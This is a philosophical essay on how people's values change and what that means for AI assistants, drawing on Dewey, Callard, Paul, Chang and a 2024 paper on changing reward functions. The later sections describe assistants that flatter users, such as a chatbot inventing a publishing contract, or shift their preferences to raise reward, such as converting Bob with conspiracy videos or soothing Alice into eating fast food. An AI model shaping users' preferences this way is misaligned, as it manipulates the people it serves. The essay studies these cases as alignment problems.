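A critic can answer that the man is still only weighing values he already had. He always wanted a better job, and style helps him get one, so his larger aims determine how much weight he gives to style. Dewey replies that if the weights were already settled, the man would not need to deliberate and could simply look at the suits and take one. That doesn't follow, because applying settled priorities can take a lot of work, as it does when comparing mortgages.

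Dewey has a better reply in the case where the man expects his own tastes to change. The man can't work out from his liking for cheap suits, or from his wish for a better job, how much to defer to a later self who will find the suits shabby. Weights can be fitted afterwards to whatever he buys, so a critic couldn't use them as evidence that he already had a priority covering this. Suppose that seeing the suits in a different order would have led him to different weights, and that on reflection he would have endorsed them just as firmly. Then there was no single set of weights for him to discover. This probably happens with some choices and not others, and we can't tell from Dewey's examples how often. Dewey's reply does succeed against the claim that deliberation can only ever add up values a person already has.

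The man first took style seriously because of the interviews, but he may also come to enjoy it for its own sake. A means would then have become an end, as it did with Nadia's Saturdays.

### The argument and its premises

Dewey's case against fixed ends comes down to a short argument:

1. What an end is worth depends on what it takes to reach it and on what follows from reaching it.
2. People learn much of this only by inquiring and acting.
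3. So it is irrational to treat an end as settled before inquiring and acting.

One objection to the claim about worth is that a cure for a child's illness is just as valuable whether it costs ten pounds or ten million. The price affects whether anyone should pursue the cure, but not how good it would be to have. Dewey can accept this and reply that a judgement meant to guide action has to consider everything the end involves, including its price. That reply is reasonable, but it limits the claim to whether an end is worth adopting, and leaves open whether some things are good regardless of what it takes to get them.

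Taking pleasure in another person's suffering is a harder case, because it seems bad whatever follows from it. Dewey replies that character and consequences cannot be separated so neatly. On his view, laughing at the victims of an earthquake strengthens a disposition that usually leads to cruelty, so people are right to condemn even a laugh that harms nobody. He adds that decent people despise such laughter without first working out its effects, and that they can endorse this reaction when they later consider what the trait usually leads to. But a dying man who laughs alone at news of the earthquake has no time left to become crueller, and many people would say his laughter is bad in itself, not because of the usual effects of such laughter. Dewey can explain why they condemn the man, but they would probably not accept that explanation as their reason.

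The claim about learning is truer in some cases than in others. Someone buying a train ticket has almost nothing to find out, and Dewey would leave her to her habits. Even with larger ends, people can learn a lot without acting, by asking others or through the rehearsal Dewey describes. Nadia could have learned from a spreadsheet in January that a small restaurant makes very little money. It would have been harder for her to learn that she would love teaching, since she had never taught and nothing had prompted her to imagine it. Dewey's general explanation is that what a person foresees and overlooks depends on the character she has now. Her imagination is therefore least reliable about the ends that would change her most.

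Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not follow if fixing an end early brings benefits that outweigh the risk of being wrong, and it often does. A landlord will not hold a site for a tenant whose plans are provisional, and someone who reconsiders a friendship every month is not a good friend. Early experience can also mislead. A beginner's first weeks with a violin sound awful, and someone who revised her ends after each practice would give up before she could hear what the instrument is good for. People working to acquire a value they do not yet fully grasp, a process Agnes Callard calls aspiration, have to persist through weeks like these.

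Dewey knew that people can reconsider too much, and *Human Nature and Conduct* includes fear of taking responsibility for a decision among the vices of reflection. He objects to ends that people fix before they have looked into them, and to what a fixed end does to their judgement. Someone absorbed in one aim starts to notice only the consequences that favour it. "Deliberation is rational in the degree in which forethought flexibly remakes old aims", he writes, and the opposite fault is to let a predetermined aim decide what one foresees. This supports only the conclusion that people should look into an end before they commit themselves to it, and should stay able to notice evidence against it afterwards. How firmly they should hold it depends on what they would lose by wavering. Dewey gives no rule for that, beyond saying that people have reason to think again when their activity is blocked.

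### Does there have to be a final end?

The standard objection to Dewey is that judging ends by their consequences never settles whether they are good. *Value and Valuation*, an encyclopedia article, gives the example of a stick of wood that is useful for making a violin. The violin is good because it produces music, and the experience of hearing the music may be good for its own sake. If nothing were good for its own sake, the chain would go on forever and nothing would give the stick its value. So either there is some final end that reasoning doesn't supply, or people's desires supply the ends and reason works out how to satisfy them. The second option is close to the idea behind goal-satisfaction designs.

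For Dewey, means and ends are roles that a thing has for someone in a particular situation, not permanent features of the thing. Hearing a sonata may be an end for a woman at a concert and a means for a student who has to play it next week. A person can also prize something while using it, as a carpenter may love a well-balanced chisel. In Dewey's view, deliberation doesn't have to justify each end by a further one, because it only has to resolve the trouble that started it. A mariner deciding where to shelter from a storm can stop once he has an answer, without ranking every port by its contribution to the best possible life.

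Dewey admits that something always goes unquestioned: "judgment at some point runs against the brute act of holding something dear". The woman at the ditch does not ask whether she should mind being injured, but she could on another occasion, perhaps if she were thinking of taking up rock climbing. This answers the demand for a final end. Every deliberation may rest on some value that the person isn't questioning at the time, but they needn't all rest on the same one, just as everyone has a mother but not the same mother.

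Welchman argues on Dewey's behalf that someone who takes each trouble as it comes can still lead a coherent life, because habits keep people fairly consistent and a person's present situation is much wider than the present moment. As she writes, her own situation includes a noon meeting, a sick child to phone, a dog to take to the vet, next week's lectures and a vote in the coming Canadian election. A phone call on the way to the meeting is barely a problem unless the caller tells her that the child needs a clinic at once. Careers and children are part of the situation too, so a solution that damaged them would be a poor one.

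A more serious difficulty is that a person can resolve a trouble in a bad way. A nurse who is distressed by her patients' pain could solve her problem by ceasing to care about them. Dewey makes a similar objection to hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only good, because a hedonist could improve the balance of pleasure over pain by becoming callous. But the callous nurse can also get on with her work undisturbed, so she seems to pass Dewey's own test. He answers that false solutions are exposed later, when the concerns a person has suppressed come back. That sometimes happens, but he also concedes that wrongdoers become less and less able to notice such signs, so his test would fail the nurse when she most needed it. Dewey has shown that deliberation can stop without a final end, but not what makes one stopping point better than another.

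### Whether growth has a direction

Dewey's answer to that problem is growth. He thought a good outcome leaves a person seeing more in what she does and better able to deal with what comes next. Critics ask what this growth should be towards, since a burglar can also grow more skilful. In *Experience and Education* (1938), Dewey accepted that the burglar is growing in one respect, but asked whether this helps or hinders his growth in general. A life of burglary presumably hinders it, since it limits whom he can trust and what he can do openly.

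Dewey also denies that anyone needs a picture of perfection to recognise an improvement. A doctor can treat a patient without first working out what perfect health would be, because she knows a good deal about actual illnesses and recoveries and can tell whether the patient's breathing is easier than it was yesterday. This argument is good where people agree on what the problem is. If Nadia has promised the same Saturday to a supplier and to six neighbours, she can see without a theory of the good life that any plan that lets her keep both promises is better than the one she has.

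The reply helps much less with her main choice. As a restaurant owner she would learn to run a business, manage staff and cook under pressure. As a teacher she would learn to explain, to be patient and to notice what a beginner has misunderstood. Either life would resolve her present conflict and leave her room to grow, so the test that rules out burglary doesn't choose between them. It may also be biased against some good lives, such as that of a monk who deliberately gives up most of his options. Welchman tries to supply more of a standard by developing Dewey's view into an account of welfare as faring well over time. On this account, people need to avoid threats to their lives, their abilities and the communities they depend on, and they need outlets for their interests that don't work against one another. Welchman accepts that such general conditions can identify some choices as unwise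 but will rarely settle what a particular person should do. The appeal to growth is therefore the weakest of Dewey's replies to his critics. Growth would also be a poor target for an assistant, because the assistant's maker could describe almost any change in a user as growth.

### Why he would not define the good by informed preferences

Dewey described the good as what people approve of wanting after calm, informed reflection, which is close to saying that it is what they would want if they were well informed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he differed from the usual theory partly over character. That theory adjusts for a person's mistaken beliefs but not for her character, so a spiteful man with perfect information might just want more effective revenge. Dewey thought that before people endorse a desire, they should ask whether they could approve of someone who had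 it. People can sensibly ask this about themselves, but an assistant that asked it on a user's behalf would be judging the user's character, which is much more intrusive than correcting her factual beliefs.

He also thought that inquiry never reaches a point where a person is fully informed, because circumstances keep changing and people keep inventing ways to live that nobody had considered. A list of every option open to Nadia in January would have left out the lessons, because they began with a question from a neighbour. What she wants after careful reflection is therefore good evidence of what is good for her, but it can't define what is good for her, because later experience can always overturn it.

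His most unusual objection is that fully informed people would have nothing left to find out, and finding things out is a large part of what makes a human life good. Someone who wants the final answer about what is valuable without the years of learning in effect wants to skip the life. Defenders of informed preferences can answer with the philosopher Peter Railton's proposal, from the 1980s, that what matters is what a person's fully informed self would want her actual, less informed self to pursue. A fully informed Nadia could want the actual Nadia to spend her Saturdays finding things out. This answers the objection about skipping life, but the others remain. The fully informed Nadia still has the actual Nadia's character, and if some of the actual Nadia's ends will take shape only as she acts, the fully informed Nadia would have to know how she will respond to experiences that could go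 several ways.

### Later accounts of reasoning about ends

Aristotle wrote that people deliberate about means and not about ends, and much of later philosophy accepted this. Aurel Kolnai disagreed in *Deliberation Is of Ends* (1962), arguing that serious deliberation is often about which of several competing ends to pursue. David Wiggins, in *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (1976), argued that readers had interpreted Aristotle too narrowly. The Greek phrase usually translated as "means" covers whatever contributes to an end, including what would count as achieving it. Someone who wants a good holiday has to decide what a good holiday would be before she can look up trains. Wiggins thought no rule could determine this, because it depends on noticing which features of her situation matter.

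Henry Richardson turned this idea into a method in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). A person makes a vague end more specific by adding where, when, how or for whom, so that whatever satisfies the new version also satisfies the old one. She then chooses the version that fits best with her other ends. The step from "good food for local people" to twelve seats and lunch only fits this pattern. This method gives more guidance than Dewey's advice to remake old aims flexibly, because it explains how an end can change and still be recognisably the same. Nadia's cookery school has no dining room, so it does not satisfy "a restaurant of my own", and she cannot have reached it by making that end more specific. She might have reached it from a vaguer end behind the restaurant, such as wanting to work with food among people she knows. Otherwise she has replaced one end with another, and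 would have to defend the new one by how well it fits with her other ends.

Elijah Millgram's *Practical Induction* (1997) is closer to Dewey in relying on experience. Millgram argues that people learn what matters to them much as they learn other general facts, by generalising from particular cases. Pleasure, boredom and disappointment are signs of how well things are going. A person who could reason only about how to satisfy her existing desires could not learn from these signs, and she would do badly in a world where she kept meeting new situations. Nadia has been absorbed on a dozen Saturdays and bored in every meeting about extractor fans, and from this she can infer that teaching matters to her.

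On Millgram's account, her Saturdays are evidence about something, and more evidence should bring her closer to the truth. Dewey thought that judging and acting also help determine what the value will be, so a different series of Saturdays might have led her, just as reasonably, to a different end. On either account, she has little evidence so far. She has taught a few friendly neighbours for free, and she doesn't yet know what it is like to teach strangers who have paid.

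## Ways in which a person's values change

Millgram and Dewey disagree about whether Nadia's Saturdays reveal a value or help create one, and each could be right about different people. A person may discover a value she already had, work to acquire one she lacks, come out of an experience with new values, commit herself to one of two good lives, or drift into new values without noticing. These changes often overlap, but help that suits one kind of change can do harm in another.

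### Discovering what one already cared about

A person discovers a value when she learns that it was already influencing what she did and felt. A comic poem by Piet Hein, which the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit quotes in a note to *Big Decisions* (2006), suggests that someone who can't make up her mind should toss a coin, because while it is in the air she will notice what she is hoping for. If Nadia tosses for the lease and finds herself hoping to lose, she seems to have discovered that she doesn't want it.

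But she may only be reacting against whatever she is about to give up. A preference she already had should come out the same however she checks for it. If she tossed again on Thursday and this time hoped to win, neither toss would have shown her what she had wanted all along.

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that preferences can fail this test. For *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), they showed 173 students pairs of bets that were worth almost the same on average. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the risky bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students chose one bet from each pair, and later gave the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of these students, 127 put a higher price on the risky bet every time they had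 chosen the safe one. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected a flaw in the method, so in 1979 they ran their own version with real money and tighter controls. They found the same reversals.

Slovic concluded that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, and that how they are asked influences the preference they form. This is probably not true of everything they want. Few people had a view on such bets before the experiment, whereas a parent wants her sick child to recover however anyone phrases the question. Large decisions may be more like the bets, because most people face each one only once or twice. McCoy and Ullman (2019), in *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents*, ask whether people facing such decisions have any preferences to base them on. If Nadia has none, she might favour teaching when her assistant asks her to choose between the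 two lives, and the restaurant when it asks what she would pay for each.

Choosing something can also make a person like it more. In 1956 Jack Brehm asked 225 women students to rate eight household products, such as a toaster and a desk lamp, choose one of two to keep, and then rate all eight again. Ratings of the chosen product went up and ratings of the rejected one went down. Keith Chen and Jane Risen argued in 2010 that this would happen even if nobody's liking had changed. Suppose a woman likes the toaster slightly more than the lamp but rates them equally at first. She will probably choose the toaster, and she will probably rate it higher the second time, because her choice and her new ratings both reflect the preference she already had.

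Later experiments avoid this problem. Tali Sharot and colleagues (2010) told people they were choosing between holiday destinations whose names flashed up too briefly to read, but the screen showed only nonsense. People still gave higher ratings afterwards to the destinations they believed they had chosen. *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) pooled 43 studies without this flaw, with 2,191 participants, and found a moderate effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. Evidence for a related effect is weaker. In older experiments, people who wrote an essay against their own opinion moved towards the essay's view, and moved further if they had felt free to refuse. A study published in 2024, in which 39 laboratories repeated one of these experiments with 4,898 participants, found that feeling free to refuse made no difference.

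Choosing something therefore does seem to change how much a person likes it, though psychologists still dispute why. According to *Constructive Alignment*, the change occurs most often when the original preference was weak or uncertain. If Nadia signs the lease on Friday, she may well like the idea of the restaurant more by July. Her assistant shouldn't take this as evidence that she wanted it all along.

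### Aspiration

People sometimes work to acquire a value they don't yet have, which the philosopher Agnes Callard calls aspiration. For example, a student takes a music appreciation class because she would like to love classical music, but she finds most symphonies dull and promises herself chocolate if she listens to the end. In an interview with Richard Marshall, Callard argued that the two usual accounts of how people acquire values both fail to explain this case. If the student's surroundings had given her a love of music, she would not have had to work for it. She also can't have decided to love music for its own sake, because she doesn't yet grasp what there is to love. Callard thinks the process is more like learning than deciding.

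Agnes Callard distinguishes aspiration from ambition. An ambitious person already knows what she will get from succeeding. A politician who knows exactly why she wants to be president is ambitious, though she may start to aspire if the office turns out to have value she hadn't understood. Someone who travels around Europe hoping to "find herself" isn't aspiring unless she is looking for something more specific.

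In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), Callard argues that aspirants act on "proleptic" reasons, which anticipate a value the person cannot yet fully appreciate. If a student trying to learn to love music said she was listening because music is valuable in itself, she would be claiming a love she doesn't yet have. If she said she wanted a good grade, she would sound like a classmate who would happily take the grade without the music. Giving both reasons would describe someone who already loves music and also wants a grade. Callard concludes that the student has a single reason with two sides. One side appeals to the person she is now through rewards such as grades and chocolate, though she is a little embarrassed that grades matter to her. The other points to the person she is trying to become.

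Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, doubts that anyone needs this new kind of reason. He used to hate running but liked being outdoors, clearing his head and meeting a challenge. As he kept running, it became less painful, and he began to enjoy things he hadn't noticed about it, such as his control over his own fatigue. He says he had enough ordinary reasons to run at every stage, and those reasons changed as he did. He also points out that people rarely understand their goals completely, and that reasons often combine rather than simply adding up. For example, an athlete's desire for a difficult opponent and desire to win are not two separate goals.

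Katsafanas is probably right that ordinary reasons can explain why the student keeps listening. But an assistant that acted only on her current reasons would still serve her badly. If she said she needed a good grade, it could summarise each symphony so that she never had to hear one. Similarly, an assistant that saw how much Katsafanas hated running could have found him a hiking club that offered fresh air and a challenge without the pain. Both would have got what they needed or enjoyed at the time, but she would have lost the chance to come to love symphonies, and he would have lost the chance to come to love running.

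A harder case is a man who sets out to develop contempt for foreigners. He finds mentors, practises, and pushes through the weeks when it feels unnatural. Callard would say he isn't aspiring, because aspiration is a way of learning what is valuable, and nobody can learn something false. Yet his efforts look just like the music student's, and they may feel the same to him. An assistant designed to support only aspiration would therefore have to judge whether what the user was trying to value was worth valuing.

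### Transformative experience

A person's values can also change through an experience, without her working towards the change as an aspirant does. Paul (2019), in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, imagines that Dracula offers to make someone a vampire. All the vampires this person has met are delighted with their new lives, including an old friend who was once disgusted by blood. They also tell her that she can't know what being a vampire is like until she becomes one. Paul, a philosopher at Yale, calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person what a new kind of experience is like, which she couldn't have learned in any other way, and also changes her core preferences. Her main real-life example is having a first child.

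Standard decision theory tells a person to compare her options by expected value:

$$EV(a) = \sum_i p_i\, v_i$$

For each possible outcome $i$ of an option $a$, $p_i$ is its probability and $v_i$ is its value to her. Paul argues that if she cares about what life as a parent will be like, she can't supply the values $v_i$ beforehand. Having the child may also change what she values, so even a number that was right for her now could be wrong for the person who has to live with the outcome. (Richard Pettigrew has proposed a way to weigh the preferences of past, present and future selves in such cases.)

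The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reports several objections to Paul's argument. Elizabeth Harman thinks that someone who helped raise a much younger sibling already knows a good deal about parenthood. Amy Kind argues that a person with a good imagination can build on the experience of babysitting to imagine being a parent. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa give the example of a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside enjoys the experience but nobody can describe it, and it seems perfectly rational to look. Paul replies that a person who looks is relying on other people's reports of value, not on what the experience will be like for her. Paul thinks that when a decision will define her life, she needs to assign the value herself for the choice to be authentically hers.

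Even on that reply, someone can choose rationally without knowing what the experience is like. It is also unclear why relying on good testimony should make a choice less one's own. The vampire example raises a more serious doubt about testimony, since Dracula's bite may make people approve of being vampires whether or not it was good for them. If a change gives people the preferences by which they later judge it, their satisfaction is weaker evidence than it seems that the change was good for them.

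Sarah Moss has pointed out another weakness of statistics. Suppose half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous, but only a tenth of those who refuse an epidural do. A woman who hasn't decided about the epidural can't conclude that her chance is one half. An assistant with records of a million parents would face the same problem if it didn't know which of them its user resembled. More research on parents may not settle Paul's argument either. A project described by the Templeton Foundation surveys people before and after a birth to see whether they feel they have learned something profound that they could only have learned by having the child. Many may feel this, but that wouldn't show they couldn't have learned it another way.

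The hardest cases for Paul's critics involve gaining a new sense. A woman deaf from birth who is considering an operation to let her hear has no similar experience to draw on, and hearing might also change which friendships and which community matter most to her. Opening a restaurant is less extreme, because Nadia could learn much of what she needs to know by working in one for a month.

### Commitment between options on a par

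Sometimes a person knows a great deal about two options and still can't rank them. In *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit (1985) mentions someone gifted enough to become either a concert pianist or a mathematician. Suppose neither career is better for this person, and an extra £500 a year for the mathematics job wouldn't settle the choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap. Some philosophers conclude that the careers can't be compared. But Ruth Chang argues in *Hard Choices* (2017) that they are "on a par", meaning that they can be compared even though neither is better and they aren't equally good. On her view, the choice would still be hard if the person knew every fact about both careers.

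But she can commit herself, according to Chang. Philosophers usually describe rationality as recognising reasons and responding to them. Chang (2021), in *What is it to be a Rational Agent?*, proposes that rational people also create reasons. By committing to music, the pianist gives herself a reason to pursue it that she didn't have before. She does this deliberately, whereas the people in Brehm's experiment came, without trying, to like what they had chosen.

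Chang holds that people can create reasons by committing to something, but only when the reasons they already have don't settle the matter, so commitment can't turn a worse option into a better one. This avoids the objection that a person could make it worthwhile to spend her life counting blades of grass just by deciding that it was. A harder problem is that if the pianist can create a reason, she can presumably withdraw it the next day. A promise to someone else doesn't have this weakness, because the other person has to release her. Her commitment may therefore depend on what develops from it, such as years of practice and colleagues who rely on her, and those are reasons of the ordinary kind.

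Commitment still differs from picking at random. In Ullmann-Margalit's example of picking, someone takes one sweet from a bowl of identical ones. Someone who has picked a sweet would swap it for another plus a penny. But once the pianist has committed herself to music, she may turn down an offer from a mathematics department that she would have accepted a week earlier. An assistant relying on her old preferences would treat her refusal as a mistake.

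### Big decisions and drift

The philosopher Ullmann-Margalit thought that decision theory works for middle-sized decisions roughly as Newton's physics works for middle-sized objects. She called one kind of personal decision that is too big for the theory "opting". A person who opts knows that the decision is irreversible and likely to change their central beliefs and desires. Afterwards, the option they rejected keeps a "shadow presence" in their life, and they may measure their success against it. One of her examples is King Edward VIII giving up the throne for the woman he loved.

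When a person learns something new, decision theorists can calculate from her old beliefs how her other beliefs should change. Ullmann-Margalit thought that opting, or making a life-changing decision, can cause a deeper change in how a person organises her experience and comes to value things. She can't work out her new outlook from her old one, so she has to judge each option by standards that she may no longer hold once she has taken it. *Big Decisions* describes a man who put off having children because his friends had all become boring when they had them. He then had a child, became just as boring, and was happy. Ullmann-Margalit asks who is entitled to say whether he chose correctly.

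Ullmann-Margalit contrasts opting with two other ways into a new life. A convert knows that her life is about to change but doesn't feel that she has a choice, and she later thinks of her old life as wrong. A drifter knows that she is making decisions but not that they add up to a big one. Ullmann-Margalit cites research suggesting that many criminal careers develop this way, without the person ever deciding to become a criminal. Chang uses "drifting" a little differently. Philosophy Break's *Ruth Chang on making difficult life decisions* gives the example of a young person who goes into law because it is secure and the family approves, without ever committing to it. Such a person may know that the decision is a big one.

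Drift can turn out well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a couple who meet for coffee, then for dinner, and decades later find that love has changed how each of them sees the world, though no single step changed it. Emigration is a more difficult example. Cardiff University's *Choosing for changing selves I* cites research by the psychologist Anat Bardi suggesting that emigrants' values shift towards those of the society they have joined. Suppose a woman emigrates for work and realises ten years later that she cares much less about her extended family. She chose to move but not to change in this way. She may now approve of the change, but she is judging it partly by the values she drifted into.

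Ullmann-Margalit suggests breaking a big decision into small, reversible steps, such as teaching abroad for a term before accepting a permanent post there. Drifting also proceeds by small steps, but the person taking the trial term knows what the steps may lead to and can still come home.

Ji applies these ideas to AI. In one case, a chatbot spent several months praising the poems that a security guard in Guangdong wrote in his spare time. It offered him an invented publishing contract worth 100,000 yuan and sent him to meet an agent who never came. In another, a student chooses computer science because AI makes it look valuable, while AI is also automating the junior jobs the degree used to lead to. Ji calls the danger an "illusion of opting", in which a person seems to be making a meaningful choice while losing the ability to make one. Ji proposes that AI systems admit what prediction can't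 settle, fit advice to the person's circumstances and ability to absorb a mistake, and help people return to paths they abandoned because of bad advice.

Ji's examples don't quite establish a new kind of harm. The guard was harmed by a fabrication, which an accurate chatbot would not have produced. The student may have received sound advice about a job market that later changed, which could also have happened with a human careers adviser. Ji also describes conversion as coercion, whereas Ullmann-Margalit's convert feels compelled without anyone forcing her. Ullmann-Margalit's account is more useful here because an assistant could make one future look inevitable without coercing anyone. She even suspected that people facing a big decision sometimes get themselves to see one option as inevitable so that they don't have to choose.

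### Whether deeper values stay fixed

A defender of goal-satisfaction designs can accept every one of these stories and deny that anyone's values changed. On this view, people have a few deep values that stay the same, and only their ideas about how to serve them change. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker defended a strong form of it in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977). They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and look the same to everyone. One of their examples is a growing love of music. In simplified form:

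$$U = U(M, Z), \qquad M = f(t, K)$$

$U$ is the person's utility, $M$ is how much music appreciation she gets and $Z$ is everything else she wants. She produces appreciation from hours of listening, $t$, and the skill she has built up from past listening, $K$. As her skill grows, each hour yields more appreciation, so she listens more. Callard's student comes to love symphonies without any change in $U$.

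The theory explains some cases very well. A new father would pay £100 for a night's sleep because sleep has become scarce, not because he has acquired a love of it. The theory predicts, for example, that older people will take up fewer demanding new pursuits, because they have less time to enjoy the skill. It is also a useful reminder that people's behaviour can change without a change in their values.

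The claim that tastes are the same for everyone is more doubtful. If it were true, people with the same information, skills and resources should end up wanting much the same things. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*, by Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, rejects a related assumption, which it calls the Axiom of Rational Convergence. The axiom holds that rational people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would come to agree on their beliefs, values and plans. The paper argues that many disagreements persist however much education and time to think people have. A defender of the axiom could answer that nobody has yet reasoned under ideal conditions. The paper doesn't claim to disprove the axiom, and compares giving it up to choosing a different geometry.

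Their argument is about agreement between people, so each person could still have her own fixed values. But it removes one reason for believing that she does. If good reasoning led everyone to the same values, it would lead Nadia to them too, whichever Saturdays she happened to have. Without that convergence, someone who thinks Nadia would reach the same values by every reasonable route needs a separate argument. Sharot's experiment is weak evidence against that view, because chance decided which holidays people believed they had chosen, and those beliefs affected which ones they came to like.

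A more modest defender can drop the claim about everyone and say only that Nadia has some fixed deep value, such as being absorbed in what she does. This version can be tested. If teaching people to cook is only a means to absorption, she should give it up for a video game that absorbs her more. If she refuses, the defender can say that her deep value is absorption in something useful to others. If she also turns down a more absorbing job in a charity's accounts department, the defender has to make the deep value even more specific. Each revision brings the deep value closer to teaching people to cook, which is the value it was supposed to explain.

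With no limit on such revisions, nothing could refute the theory. Suppose $V_h(x)$ is how much Nadia would value an outcome $x$ after a history of experiences $h$. A defender can always define

$$U^*(x, h) = V_h(x)$$

and say that $U^*$ has never changed. This is true of anyone, however often her values change, because $U^*$ includes all the changes. It is also useless to an assistant, which would have to know in advance what she would value after every possible history. The reply that deeper values are fixed is therefore a good explanation of particular cases when it names the value beforehand, but as a general claim it only redescribes them.

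Some people who write about AI alignment think that what stays fixed is a person's standards for how her other values should change. Nadia, for example, may always have wanted her values to come from experience and honest reflection, not from pressure. This is plausible for some people, although these standards can change too, as a religious convert's often do. Even when they don't, an assistant that served standards like Nadia's would have to let her try things and reconsider them, which is also what supporters of value formation want.

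### What each change asks of a helper

If a person is discovering what she cares about, a helper can ask her about it in several ways and check whether her answers agree. If they don't agree, it should tell her rather than choose the answer that is easiest to act on.

Aspirants need something closer to a teacher. Callard objects to treating students as customers who already know what they want from their education, and to instilling the teacher's own preferences in them. Teachers should instead provide a "supportive environment" in which students can find what they can't yet describe. For the music student, this might mean suggesting a symphony slightly beyond her and declining to write the summary that would get her the grade.

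Before a transformative experience, an assistant can gather facts and testimony, and explain how the people who gave the testimony differ from the user. It can also look for a trial that would show her some of what the experience is like. It should not present a forecast of her happiness as decisive. A user choosing between two options that are on a par needs an accurate account of both, without a ranking that makes one seem better. Once she has committed to one, she needs help following through. A user who is drifting mainly needs someone to point out what her actions are leading to while she can still change course.

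These kinds of help can conflict. Pointing out that Nadia hasn't called a supplier since May would be useful if she were drifting away from the restaurant. But if she were an aspiring restaurateur in a dull stretch, or had only lapsed, the same remark might persuade her that she had already given up. Her assistant can't tell from the June records which of these is happening, so it could ask the landlord for two more weeks and help her arrange one class for paying strangers.

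## Whose preferences count when a person changes

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) begins with the case of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and order her fast food. The assistant can't respect both her earlier preference and her current one. She may only be having a lapse, or she may have thought about it and no longer care much about healthy eating.

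The case gets harder if the assistant helped to change Alice. Suppose its developer trained it to maximise her long-term satisfaction, and during training it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. It does so, and she ends up eating fast food without guilt and is pleased with the assistant. The Alice who first asked for help would have been horrified, but if only her final opinion counts, the assistant has done its job perfectly.

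### A model in which preferences can move

In the assistance game, the parameter $\theta$ stood for what the user wants and never changed. Carroll and colleagues let it change, in a model they call a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP):

$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, R_\theta \rangle$$

$\mathcal{S}$ is the set of world states and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions open to the assistant. $\Theta$ contains every condition of mind the person could come to be in, and $R_\theta$ is the score she would give a step if she were in condition $\theta$. The main novelty is the transition function:

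$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

The transition function gives the joint probability of the next world state and the person's next condition, so the assistant's action $a_t$ can change her as well as the world. Her condition includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because current reward-learning methods cannot reliably separate them.

Bob is the paper's main example. His assistant can show him conspiracy videos or do nothing. A video makes him a conspiracy theorist, and a step without one turns him back. He scores the two actions as follows:

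| | Bob as he was | Bob once converted |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant does nothing | 10 | −100 |
| The assistant shows a video | −100 | 100 |

The original Bob wants no videos, even at times when he would enjoy them, while the converted Bob always wants them. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous because no plan scores best under both sets of preferences.

Suppose the designer adds up how satisfied Bob is at each step. Over two steps, doing nothing scores 20 and showing videos scores −100 + 100 = 0, so the assistant leaves him alone. Over three steps, doing nothing scores 30, but showing videos scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the assistant converts him, although he was against it at the start.

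Adding $\theta$ to the description of the world doesn't avoid the problem, because a single reward function still has to score a step that Bob would judge differently in each of his two conditions. If the function uses whichever condition he is in at the time, it is the same rule that led the assistant to convert him. Better information wouldn't help either, since the assistant in the model already knows exactly how Bob would change and what he would think afterwards.

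### Eight ways to score a changing person

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, each of which gives a different answer to the question of whose scores should count.

| Objective | What the assistant maximises | Why it seems right | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The total score, with each step judged by the person as she is at that step | She is the one living through that moment | It can pay to change her into someone who gives higher scores |
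| Final reward | The total score, with every step judged by the person as she is at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | It can pay to produce a person who approves, and Bob's assistant converts him even over one step |
| Initial reward | The total score, with every step judged by the person as she was at the start | If later changes don't count, there seems to be no reason to cause them | It can freeze her first preferences, make her miserable, or change her anyway |
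| Natural shifts reward | The total score, judged at each step by the person she would probably have been without the assistant | She can develop in her own way | It gives up on helping her develop better than she would have alone, and can still change her |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only plans that leave her preferences to develop as they would have without the assistant | It rules out influence | It often leaves the assistant with nothing useful to do |
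| Myopic reward | The score of the next step only, judged by the person as she is now | An assistant that ignores the future cannot plan to change her | Some influence pays off immediately, and the assistant is less capable |
| Privileged reward | The total score, judged by one condition that the designer considers correct | Some states of mind are better judges than others | The designer has to choose the condition, and the assistant may still move her away from it |
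| ParetoUD | A plan that every possible version of her rates at least as highly as inaction, and that no other such plan improves on | It makes things worse for no version of her | Inaction is often the only plan that passes |

Several of these resemble existing methods. A recommender system that learns to maximise clicks over a long session comes close to real-time reward, and inverse reinforcement learning comes close to initial reward. RLHF resembles final reward if each word counts as a step, and myopic reward if each reply does. Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition is a privileged reward, though nobody could ever be in the condition it privileges. All these comparisons depend on simplifying assumptions, such as the system being able to tell what condition a person is in.

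Real-time reward can even go against a preference that a person holds both before and after she changes. In another example, she scores inaction at 5 and interference at 0. After the assistant interferes, she scores them at 25 and 20, so she still prefers inaction. Over three steps, inaction earns 15, while interfering twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Someone who thinks the numbers measure happiness might accept this, since she ends up happier. But if the numbers are only her ratings of the assistant's actions, the assistant has overruled her to get higher ratings.

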